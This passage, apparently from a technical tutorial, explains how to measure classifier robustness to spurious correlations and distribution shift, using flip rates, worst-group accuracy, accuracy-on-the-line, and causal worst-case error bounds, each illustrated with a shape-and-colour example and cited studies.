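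A drop in accuracy can leave the share of flipped answers uncertain, because the two bounds can be far apart. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) distorted the pictures in a multiple-choice test and measured how far the accuracy of nine vision-language models fell. The models averaged about 88% on the original pictures. Severe darkening lowered that average by 1.6 percentage points, and a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. If neither distortion changed the right answers, darkening flipped between 1.6% and 25% of the models' answers, and the blur flipped between 8.1% and 32%. These ranges overlap, so the accuracies alone don't establish that the blur flipped more answers. The extra mistakes probably reflect general instability rather than a spurious correlation, as with the slightly brighter physics pictures.

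The relation holds only if the correct labels stay the same. Flipping the pictures vertically was one of the most damaging changes that Saxena and colleagues tried, but it can also change the right answer to a question about which object is above another. A model that kept its original correct answer to such a question would then lose accuracy despite a flip rate of zero. The relation also requires the same cases before and after the change. A natural test set contains different cases, so the poor camera could lower the shape-only classifier's accuracy by 15 points without any flips.

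### Worst-group accuracy

The usual score on benchmarks for spurious correlations is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group of test examples that share a label and nuisance value. The score is based on mistakes, as shifted test error is, but like the worst-case prediction change, it does not depend on how common each group is. Here are the scores for the two classifiers in the example and for one that always predicts label 1.

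| Classifier | Label 1, colour 1 | Label 1, colour 0 | Label 0, colour 1 | Label 0, colour 0 | Worst group | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-following | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Shape-only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Always label 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Worst-group accuracy is far higher for the shape-only classifier than for the colour-following one, even on data from the original sites, where the colour-following one has higher ordinary accuracy. But the constant classifier gets the same worst-group accuracy as the colour-following one, even though it ignores colour. A low score can therefore mean either that the classifier relies on the nuisance factor or that it handles one label badly for some other reason.

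Comparing accuracy between colours within a label separates these cases. Among objects with label 1, the colour-following classifier's accuracy differs by 100 points between the colours, while the constant classifier's is the same for both. If objects with the same label are otherwise alike across colours, the flip rate for that label is at least as large as this gap. The gap is not a reliable minimum when comparing two hospitals if one has sicker patients, because patients with the same label may then differ in more than their hospital.

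A high worst-group accuracy does limit the flip rate, again assuming that the groups are otherwise alike. If the accuracy is at least $w$ in every group, then $F \le 2(1 - w)$ for a change between two colours. A worst-group accuracy of 95% therefore allows at most 10% of decisions to flip, but one of 75% allows up to 50%. For example, suppose a classifier labels half of the objects correctly in both colours, another quarter correctly only in colour 1, and the last quarter correctly only in colour 0. It could score 75% in every group, like the shape-only classifier, and still flip on half of its inputs.

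### Accuracy on the line

These examples show that shifted test error can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. For several years, the evidence suggested that the problem might be rare. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared many models' accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data. The two were strongly correlated on many datasets, including variants of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation held across network designs, training settings and amounts of data, but it was weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

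Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. Formally, there is a number $a$ such that, for every model $f$ in the comparison,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f))\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion to the matching point on a normal curve, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. If $a$ is positive, models that do better on ordinary data also do better on shifted data. Many people concluded that correlations which help on ordinary data and hurt elsewhere must be uncommon.

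The shape-and-colour example suggests another explanation. Take a family of classifiers that predict from colour on a random share $q$ of the images and from shape on the rest, and let colour agree with the label at rate $r$ on the shifted test set. Then

$$\text{ordinary accuracy} = 0.75 + 0.07q, \qquad \text{shifted accuracy} = 0.75 + (r - 0.75)\,q$$

Plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a straight line for any $r$, which rises if $r$ is above 75% and falls if it is below. So if the test site has a colour agreement of 78%, the classifiers that rely most on colour look best on both tests, and a researcher sees the pattern called "accuracy on the line". The measurement is valid, but relying on colour lowers test accuracy only when the correlation is weak enough that shape predicts the label better than colour does.

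*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a benchmark as *misspecified* if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also audited datasets from two widely used benchmark suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most showed accuracy on the line. On many such benchmarks, ordinary training by ERM also gets the best shifted accuracy, as one would expect if the shift never made relying on the spurious correlations harmful.

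*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can look very different from the training data without breaking the spurious correlation. In the WILDS collection of satellite images, for example, labels are distributed differently in African and non-African regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being taken several years later. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) includes a small simulation with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. A regression on all the features did better than a regression on the causal feature alone when the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome, and did worse when that relation reversed. The relation hardly changed in a set of natural datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare the two kinds of predictor.

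A rising line does not prove that a test set is misspecified, though, because models also differ in skill. Suppose several models use only shape, but their accuracies range from 60% to 75% because some recognise shapes better than others. Each model's accuracy is the same at every site, so together they form a rising line even where the colour correlation has reversed. If a comparison includes many models like these, their differences in skill can hide how much other models rely on colour.

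*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. The researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with a planted correlation between region and label, then tested them on the original test set, which lacked that correlation. Ordinary and shifted accuracy still rose together. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy only when the researchers also corrupted many of the training labels and trained the networks until they had memorised them. Among networks that did not memorise all the corrupted labels, for example because training stopped early, the two accuracies were still positively correlated, but more weakly. The planted correlation alone did not produce the reversal, and other results in the paper suggest that label noise alone would not have done so either.

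A theorem about linear classifiers in the same paper helps explain why a classifier can rely on nuisance features without making errors on a shifted test set. A shift in the nuisance features will probably cause mistakes if the classifier gives weight to many of them, the shift pushes against those weights, and the inputs lie fairly close to the decision boundary. An intervention measures the weights, whereas a shifted test set measures their effect under one particular shift, so the same classifier can pass one test set and fail another.

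On natural data, models with higher in-distribution performance sometimes have lower out-of-distribution performance. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD performance are sometimes inversely correlated on real-world datasets*, found this pattern on several datasets, using a more varied selection of models than earlier researchers had.

### Subsets where the pattern reverses

Even if a whole test set shows accuracy on the line, part of it may show the opposite. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method called OODSelect to find such parts. It works as follows:

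1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and record each one's ordinary accuracy.
2. Record which images in the shifted test set each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset of a given size, $S$, for which the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.
4. Compute that correlation again on models that played no part in the choice.

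There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if they do not add up to $S$. The fourth step matters most because a search this flexible could otherwise find a negative correlation in pure noise.

The researchers counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as a reversal. These are the largest subsets that met this standard:

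| Test data | Shifted test set | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

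On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so the search was not just collecting hard cases. The reversal on the X-rays was weaker but did not disappear when different families of network were used to choose the subset and to check it.

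The 77% is easy to misread, because it is not the share of patients for whom better models do worse. Images on which all models perform alike have no effect on the direction of the correlation, so the search can include as many of them as it needs to reach the required size. For example, suppose a stronger and a weaker model classify 100 images:

| Images | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
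| 57 | right | right |
| 23 | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong |

The stronger model classifies 80 of the 100 images correctly, and the weaker one classifies 67 correctly. If we remove the 23 images that only the stronger model gets right, the weaker model leads by 67 to 57 on the remaining 77. The ranking is therefore reversed on a subset containing 77% of the images, although the stronger model does worse on only 10 of them.

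The search can't identify the cause of a reversal either. Mislabelled test images could produce one, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which the test counts as a mistake. The comparison with the most misclassified images does not rule this out. If nearly every model gets an image wrong, the models barely differ on it, so the correlation will be near zero whatever caused the mistakes.

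Some evidence suggests that the subsets have real structure. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict. The selected X-rays also differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how many patients had support devices, a category that could include the chest tubes that can indicate a collapsed lung. In the wildlife data, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones showed some bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, as in the training data. But finding out whether the networks use a support device would require editing the device out of the selected X-rays and checking whether the predictions change.

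The subsets also depend on what the models learned in training. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested general vision-language models on the selected images, without training them on the task, the correlations were positive again, from 0.62 to 1.00. They note that this is not a sign of robustness. The models had not learned the task from the benchmark's training data, so there was no particular reason to expect the spurious correlations in that data to affect them. The models may also have seen some of the test images during training.

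### Do the benchmarks agree?

Benchmarks designed to contain a spurious correlation often rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the published worst-group accuracies of methods for reducing reliance on spurious correlations. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Across methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

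Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should meet three criteria:

- **ERM failure:** a model trained by ERM is much less accurate on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark ranks methods in much the same way as other benchmarks on which the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty.

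To apply the last criterion, they needed a measure of that difficulty. They trained one model by ERM and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, then compared the probabilities that the two gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{inputs, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{inputs, ERM model})}$$

If $K$ is high, reducing the use of the nuisance factor greatly improves performance on the worst group. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA, a dataset of faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender, and 1.32 for Waterbirds. For NICO++ it was −0.47, which suggests the spurious correlation is not what makes that benchmark hard. DFR's contrasting results are less surprising if the two benchmarks test different things.

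ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, failed all three criteria. Under ERM, the standard deviation of its group accuracies was only 0.65 points, so no group did much worse than the others. MultiNLI, a language benchmark, failed on convergent validity. Bell and colleagues attribute this to researchers using it for a purpose its creators never intended.

As a check, the researchers built a benchmark in which models must tell animals from plants in images from Asia and Europe. Region, the nuisance factor, was so hard to detect that a simple classifier on top of a pre-trained network could not identify it better than chance, so the models had almost no nuisance information to use. Even so, the group accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.47 points, and the benchmark met the criteria for ERM failure and discriminative power, failing only on convergent validity. Gaps between groups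 can therefore appear on real images even when the nuisance factor has almost no influence, as they do for the constant classifier in the example.

Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners compute $K$ for their own data and use whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. In a trial on eight datasets, this way of choosing did best or tied for best on five, but it never beat the next-best way by much more than one percentage point. The recommendation is therefore sensible but doesn't remove much of the uncertainty. In their own runs, LISA came first on Waterbirds instead of DFR, so the top ranking on a benchmark may not be very stable.

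*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a span of text in a given passage. It ranks the models once by their accuracy on five other datasets and once by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. It measures reliance by comparing a model's accuracy on questions that a shortcut can solve and questions that it cannot.

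They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they compared the ranking by accuracy with the ranking by reliance on shortcuts, τ was above 0.8 for accuracy on TriviaQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. It was 0.70 for accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions, which involve no shift, so accuracy on two of the five shifted test sets predicted the ranking by reliance much less well than accuracy on the unshifted one.

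One likely reason is that the test sets contain the same shortcuts as the training data, a possibility Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues had already raised in *Think Twice* (2024). When Štefánik and colleagues trained a network on SearchQA instead of SQuAD, the loss of accuracy on questions without shortcuts was about five times as large. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because training on TriviaQA was almost as harmful, and TriviaQA was the best test set for detecting reliance on shortcuts. The measure of reliance also compares different questions, and those that a shortcut can solve may be easier for other reasons. Editing the same question so that the shortcut no longer works would be a cleaner test.

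### The case for natural test sets

Defenders of natural test sets can reply that a hospital about to buy a classifier wants to know how many of its own patients the classifier will misclassify, which a flip rate doesn't measure. That number depends on how common the disease is there, how the scanners differ, how ill the patients are and whether the old correlations persist. A labelled sample from the hospital reflects all of these. If the hospital resembles the site where colour agrees with the label 78% of the time, the colour-following classifier will make fewer mistakes there than the shape-only one, however easily its decisions flip.

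Some researchers argue that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate on the shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give gender and occupation as a counterexample. If they are correlated nearly everywhere, a recommendation system that relies on gender will score well on almost any natural test set, but it will give worse results to people whose occupation is less common for their gender. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this because those people are a minority in these test sets.

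The choice of measure depends partly on its purpose. If only the number of mistakes at a known site matters, accuracy on a representative sample from that site is the right measure. An intervention matters more when the classifier will be used at sites that nobody has sampled, or when relying on the nuisance factor would be wrong even if it improved accuracy.

A tester who can edit a labelled sample can use both measures. At the site with 78% agreement, swapping the colours would change 78% of the colour-following classifier's decisions from right to wrong and the other 22% from wrong to right. The hospital would then know that the classifier works at present and that its accuracy depends entirely on colour.

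Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change how a nuisance factor relates to the label. Data from before and after such an event are real, and the change may be large enough to raise the error of a model that relied on the old correlation. But a pandemic also changes who becomes ill and who goes to hospital, so some of the extra error may be unrelated to the nuisance factor. A single event also provides only one new distribution, and the next change could move the correlation further or in the other direction.

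## How large can the error become over a set of plausible shifts?

A test set from one new site measures the error under one shift. To learn how bad the error could get elsewhere, a tester can describe a whole set of distributions that the classifier might meet and look for the one on which it makes the most mistakes. If $\mathcal{P}$ is that set, the *worst-case error* is

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; P\big(f(X) \neq Y\big)$$

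Unlike the worst-case prediction change, which concerns a single input, the worst-case error compares populations and counts mistakes. (One minus the worst-group accuracy is the special case in which the set contains every mixture of the groups.)

In the shape-and-colour example, colour matches the site with probability 0.9. Suppose that where people will use the classifier, this probability, $m$, could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The label still matches the site with probability 0.9, so colour matches the label with probability $0.9m + 0.1(1-m) = 0.1 + 0.8m$.

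| Colour matches site | Colour-following: accuracy | Shape-only: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 82% | 75.6% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 18% | 75% |

The colour-following classifier's worst-case accuracy is 18%, and the shape-only classifier's is 75%. But if $m$ could fall no lower than 0.82, the colour-following classifier would have the higher worst-case accuracy, even though its worst-case prediction change would still be 0.535.

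The search is easy here because only one number varies and accuracy is a linear function of it. With dozens of variables, a tester needs a systematic way to define the set of plausible shifts and search it.

### Bounding the error with a causal model

Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, start from a *causal Bayesian network*. This is a causal graph with a table for each variable that lists the probability of each value, given the variable's direct causes. Each table describes one *mechanism*. They add the classifier as an extra node, whose parents are its inputs and whose table contains its decisions. The enlarged network gives a probability for any event that involves both the world and the classifier, such as a false negative. For a set $\mathcal{I}$ of altered networks and a bad event $e$, the *interventional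 robustness problem* is to compute

$$\text{IntRob}(\mathcal{I}, e) = \max_{\mathcal{N}' \in \mathcal{I}} \; p_{\mathcal{N}'}(e)$$

Despite the similar name, this is not the interventional robustness score, and a high value is bad.

The tester chooses which mechanisms may change. A *parametric* intervention changes the numbers in a mechanism's table, and a *structural* one can also change which variables are its causes. If colour's table can take any values, the colour-following classifier's error is highest when colour never matches the site, at 90%. If colour can also depend directly on the label, the error can reach 100%.

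Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is essentially as hard as MAP inference, which means finding the most probable values of some variables in a network given the values of others. No efficient general method for that is known, so they compute an upper and a lower bound instead. The upper bound works as follows:

1. Write the network and the classifier as logical formulas and join them.
2. Compile the result into an *arithmetic circuit*, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of any event. Each addition sums over the values of one variable.
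3. For every variable whose mechanism may change, set its probabilities to 1 and replace its additions with maximums.
4. Evaluate the circuit once, from the bottom up.

In the example, suppose the circuit's variables are ordered site, colour, label. At site 0, an object of colour 0 is misclassified with probability 0.1 and one of colour 1 with probability 0.9, so the maximum is 0.9. Site 1 has the same maximum, so the bound is 90%, which is exact. If the label comes before the colour instead, the maximum is taken over colours separately for each label. Each label then gets the colour that leads to a misclassification, and the bound is 100%. This bound is valid but loose, because colour depends only on the site in this network.

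The lower bound comes from a simple search. It changes one row of a table at a time to the values that make the bad event most likely, and stops when no change to a single row makes the event more likely. The true maximum is at least as high as any probability the search finds.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on the example of a car insurer that predicts whether a claim will have high medical costs from the customer's age, driving history and model of car. Customers might alter some of these facts to get a lower premium. The table gives the upper bounds.

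| What customers can change | False negatives | Claims with high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Driving history | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Model of car | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Cushioning inside the car | 6.1% | 12.9% |
| All three | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The classifier predicts low cost whenever driving history is "none", so anyone who can change their driving history can get that prediction. Changing the cushioning cannot alter a prediction, because cushioning is not an input and does not affect any input. Worse cushioning still increases false negatives, because it makes expensive injuries more common.

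In the eight reported tests on three networks, the gap between the bounds was at most 0.016. One test allowed about $10^{36}$ interventions, and the maximum probability of a false negative lay between 0.328 and 0.343. Compiling the circuit is the most computationally demanding step. For a medical network called hepar2, the circuit had over 120 million edges when the variables had to follow their causal order. The classifiers had only 3 to 16 discrete inputs, so the method is still far from handling the pixels of a photograph.

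It also treats each mechanism as either exactly known or completely free, so it cannot represent a range such as 0.9 to 0.1. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) removes this restriction by letting each probability lie in an interval. The new method uses the worst weights that the interval allows, whereas the earlier one takes a plain maximum. For the colour-following classifier, this gives an error of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, as in the first table.

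The paper's example is an invented disease with a severe strain that affects at most 10% of patients. Doctors treat a patient if the test result and the symptoms agree. The method gives an upper bound of 7% on the share of patients who have the severe strain and go untreated. The exact maximum is 5%, because the test is positive in half of severe cases and so disagrees with the symptoms in half of them, however common the symptoms are. The bound is higher because the calculation allows the symptom rate to differ between patients with positive and negative tests.

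On 768 benchmark problems with known answers, Wijk and colleagues overestimated the maximum by only 0.002 on average. When they attached a classifier to hepar2, the average gap between their bounds was 0.09, which could matter a lot if the bad event is a missed diagnosis.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Few testers have a complete causal model. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, need only a labelled test set and three choices: the variables $K$ whose distribution must stay the same, the variables $W$ whose distribution given $K$ may change, and a share $a$ of the data. They look for the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss:

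$$R(a) = \max_{h}\; \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(W,K)\,\mu(W,K)\big], \qquad 0 \le h \le 1, \quad \mathbb{E}[h(W,K) \mid K] = a$$

Here $\mu(W,K)$ is the expected loss for cases with given values of $W$ and $K$, and $h$ is the fraction of those cases included in the subpopulation. Under the last condition, the subpopulation includes the same share of cases from every setting of $K$, so the distribution of the fixed variables doesn't change.

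Suppose the tester fixes label and shape and lets colour change. The colour-following classifier is wrong on 18% of the images with each combination of label and shape, so its error on the worst share $a$ of the images is $0.18/a$, capped at 100%. Its error is 36% on the worst half and 82% on the worst 22%, the latter being the same as when colour matches the site only 10% of the time. The shape-only classifier's error is 25% for every share. If the tester had fixed nothing, any share up to a quarter could have consisted entirely of the shape-only classifier's mistakes, making its error 100%.

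Some cases have a high loss by chance, so picking the cases with the highest observed losses would overstate the worst-case loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead train a model to predict the loss from $W$ and $K$, choose the subpopulation from those predictions, and use the observed losses in held-out data to correct the estimate. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, argue that the proof behind this correction contains important errors and that the estimator is still biased. Their objection doesn't affect the definition of the worst-case loss, but it may mean that the confidence intervals are invalid.

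Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a classifier for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital. Doctors order certain laboratory tests more often for patients they suspect are ill, so the order itself predicts sepsis. Because ordering habits also vary between hospitals, test ordering is a plausible nuisance factor. The researchers held the patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering change.

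The hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital in the same network ordered it for 23%. In the worst subpopulations, the ordering rate reached 23% at a share of 39%. The classifier's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that share. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, between two hospitals with similar patients. The close match is also slightly odd, because a worst-case estimate should be a lower bound on accuracy. Either the change in ordering happened to be nearly the most harmful one of its size, or other differences between the hospitals caused some of the drop in accuracy.

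Test orders and sepsis were less strongly correlated in smaller subpopulations. The researchers concluded that the classifier would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, which is a useful warning for its label. But accuracy is a questionable measure here, because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis and a classifier that never diagnosed it would score 97.9% on every subpopulation.

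The share $a$ is hard to choose. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of a real group that matters. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, for example, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%. The tester can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and report the smallest share at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. If the limit is 40% error, that share is 45% for the colour-following classifier, while the shape-only classifier stays within the limit at any share.

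Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also start from a given drop in performance and measure the smallest change to the data that would cause it. The change can corrupt individual examples as well as reweight them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) favours measures of this kind because engineers can specify a tolerable error more easily than the size of a set of distributions. This is easier, but someone still has to decide whether a shift of the reported size could happen.

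### Healthy patients tested, sick patients not

A large subpopulation can still be implausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical clinic where half of the patients are sick. Doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. A classifier that uses both the test result and whether doctors ordered the test is 75% accurate.

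Among the sick patients, 27% had no test, and 27% of the healthy patients had one. The worst subpopulation that contains 20% of each group therefore consists entirely of untested sick patients and tested healthy ones, and the classifier's accuracy on it is about 16%. This subpopulation is implausible even though it contains a fifth of the data, because no hospital tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

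### Shifting a mechanism by a limited amount

Thams and colleagues prefer to specify how much each mechanism may change. If a binary variable $W$ has causes $K$, they add $\delta$ to the log-odds of $W$ given $K$ and leave the other mechanisms unchanged. The tester sets limits on $\delta$ and can let it differ between, for example, sick and healthy patients.

One way to estimate the loss after a shift is to reweight the test data. If colour matched the site only 10% of the time, each image whose colour does not match its site would get a weight of 9, and every other image a weight of 1/9. By the usual approximation, 1,000 such images carry as much information as about 120 unweighted ones. Searching over many shifts with such noisy estimates is also hard, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the original distribution by a quadratic:

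$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta\, g + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 H$$

For a single variable, the two coefficients are

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cov}(\ell, W \mid K)\big], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cov}\big(\ell, (W - \mathbb{E}[W \mid K])^2 \mid K\big)\big]$$

Both $g$ and $H$ are averages over the original data, so estimating them requires no large weights. With several mechanisms, $g$ becomes a vector and $H$ a matrix, and fast algorithms can find the worst shift within a limit on the overall size of $\delta$.

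In the shape-and-colour example, let $W$ record whether colour matches the site. For the colour-following classifier's error, $g = -0.072$ and $H = 0.0576$.

| $\delta$ | Colour matches site | True error | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| −1 | 77% | 28.6% | 28.1% |
| −2 | 55% | 46.1% | 43.9% |
| −4.39 | 10% | 82% | 105% |

The approximation is good for moderate shifts and gives an impossible answer at the far end of the range.

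Thams and colleagues found a similar pattern with a classifier that predicts gender from artificial faces. They let 31 probabilities change, such as how often older women are bald, and measured the true accuracy by generating new faces from the shifted distribution. Accuracy before any shift was 91.2%. The table gives averages over 100 runs with the overall size of $\delta$ limited to 2 and to 10.

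| How they searched / how they estimated | Tight: predicted | Tight: true | Loose: predicted | Loose: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic / quadratic | 86.3% | 87.4% | 46.6% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting / reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% | 13.0% | 59.6% |
| Quadratic / reweighting | 86.3% | 87.4% | 62.5% | 64.8% |

Using the same reweighted data to find the worst shift and to estimate its harm greatly exaggerated the harm, because the search favoured shifts whose estimated harm was high by chance. The most reliable method was to find the shift with the quadratic and then estimate its effect by reweighting.

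For the clinic, Thams and colleagues describe how a tester might tighten the limits on shifts step by step, keeping the classifier and data the same. With no limits, the worst accuracy is 16%, under an absurdly extreme shift. Limiting how far testing of the sick can change relative to testing of the healthy makes the worst case a clinic that tests nobody, with an accuracy of 50%. If testing can only rise or fall for everyone together, and can drop by at most 20 percentage points overall, the worst accuracy is 69%.

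They suggest showing experts both the worst shift and the accuracy it produces at each step. It would be safer to hide the accuracy until the experts have judged whether the shift is plausible, since a developer who wants a good result could otherwise keep narrowing the limits until the accuracy looks good.

### Weakening one link in a simulation

A tester who is worried about one particular change can skip the search and simulate it. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, did this for a classifier that predicted whether respondents to a survey of mental health among technology workers had sought treatment. They built a causal graph using an algorithm that infers causal arrows from patterns of independence, and gave it a few constraints. They then fitted an equation to each variable and used the equations to generate artificial respondents. The classifier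 did about as well on these as on real people it had not seen.

The researchers then imagined that employees lose faith in professional help, so that people still report that their mental health interferes with their work, but fewer of them seek treatment. To simulate this, they weakened the link from interference to treatment in 20 steps, up to a 50% reduction. They had decided in advance that precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, should not fall below 0.7. Precision started at about 0.78 and fell below 0.7 when the link was about 35% weaker. Over 50 repeated simulations, the 95% interval for this *breaking point* ran from 21% to 44%, so the 35% estimate is rough.

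Weakening the links from four other influential answers, one at a time, did not produce a breaking point. Importance scores alone would not have shown this difference, because all five answers ranked at the top. Three alternative causal graphs, one of them deliberately implausible, gave breaking points of 30% to 40% for the original scenario.

Tools that monitor the input distribution raised no reliable alarm as precision fell. This follows from the design, because nothing in the graph depends on treatment, so weakening a link into treatment leaves every input unchanged. Still, anyone who relies on such tools could miss a similar change, since detecting it would require labels, which may arrive months after the predictions.

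The simulation follows one line of change that the researchers chose, so the breaking point is not a worst case over a set of shifts. Several smaller changes at once might break the classifier sooner. Work interference is closer to a core feature than to a nuisance factor, so the experiment tests whether a link that developers want to use will last. The same procedure would work for a link between colour and site.

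### What the guarantees depend on

Wang and colleagues and Wijk and colleagues compute upper bounds that hold for every distribution in the chosen set, but only if the causal model is right. If the tester's graph has no arrow from label to colour, either method can give an upper bound of 90% on the colour-following classifier's error, even though the error could be 100% at a site where somebody paints objects according to their label.

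The subpopulation method doesn't need a full graph, but its results describe a real change only if the fixed variables account for the confounding between what changes and what it affects. It also cannot represent cases that are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency department records cannot be used to predict how a model will perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Thams and colleagues' method has the same limitation, and it also assumes that images with the same recorded attributes will look the same everywhere, which would not hold if a new camera were used.

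The worst-case error depends on both the model and the limits placed on the shifts. The shape-only classifier's worst accuracy is 75% only because the set lets colour change but keeps the link between label and shape fixed. Adding the site with the poor camera, where shape is 60% reliable, would lower it to 60%. A worst-case error is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which mechanisms could change, how far, and which distribution produced the worst result.

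## When does ignoring the nuisance factor protect accuracy in a new domain?

The shape-only classifier is 75% accurate however colour relates to the label, and it is tempting to expect the same of any classifier that ignores its nuisance factor. Veitch and colleagues worked out when that expectation is justified. They call a classifier *counterfactually invariant* if, for all nuisance values $z$ and $z'$,

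$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

with probability 1. In other words, its worst-case prediction change is zero for essentially every input. What this guarantees in a new domain depends on how the data arose, and above all on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts. The first, $W$, is everything the nuisance factor does not affect. The nuisance factor affects the second part, which has no causal link with the label. It also affects the third, shared part, which is a cause or an effect of the label. A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on $W$ alone. In the shape-and-colour images, $W$ is the shape, the second part is the colour, and the shared part is empty. Using this division doesn't require listing what each part contains, which helps with text, where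 a complete list would be impractical.

Prediction runs in the *causal direction* when the input causes the label. Suppose a shop wants to use the text of a product review to predict whether readers will vote it helpful. The nuisance factor is the review's sentiment, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. Sentiment and helpfulness may still be correlated through a confounder, for example if book reviews are more positive and book buyers are quicker to vote reviews helpful. The text may also have a part tied to both sentiment and helpfulness (a shared part), because an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which readers find helpful.

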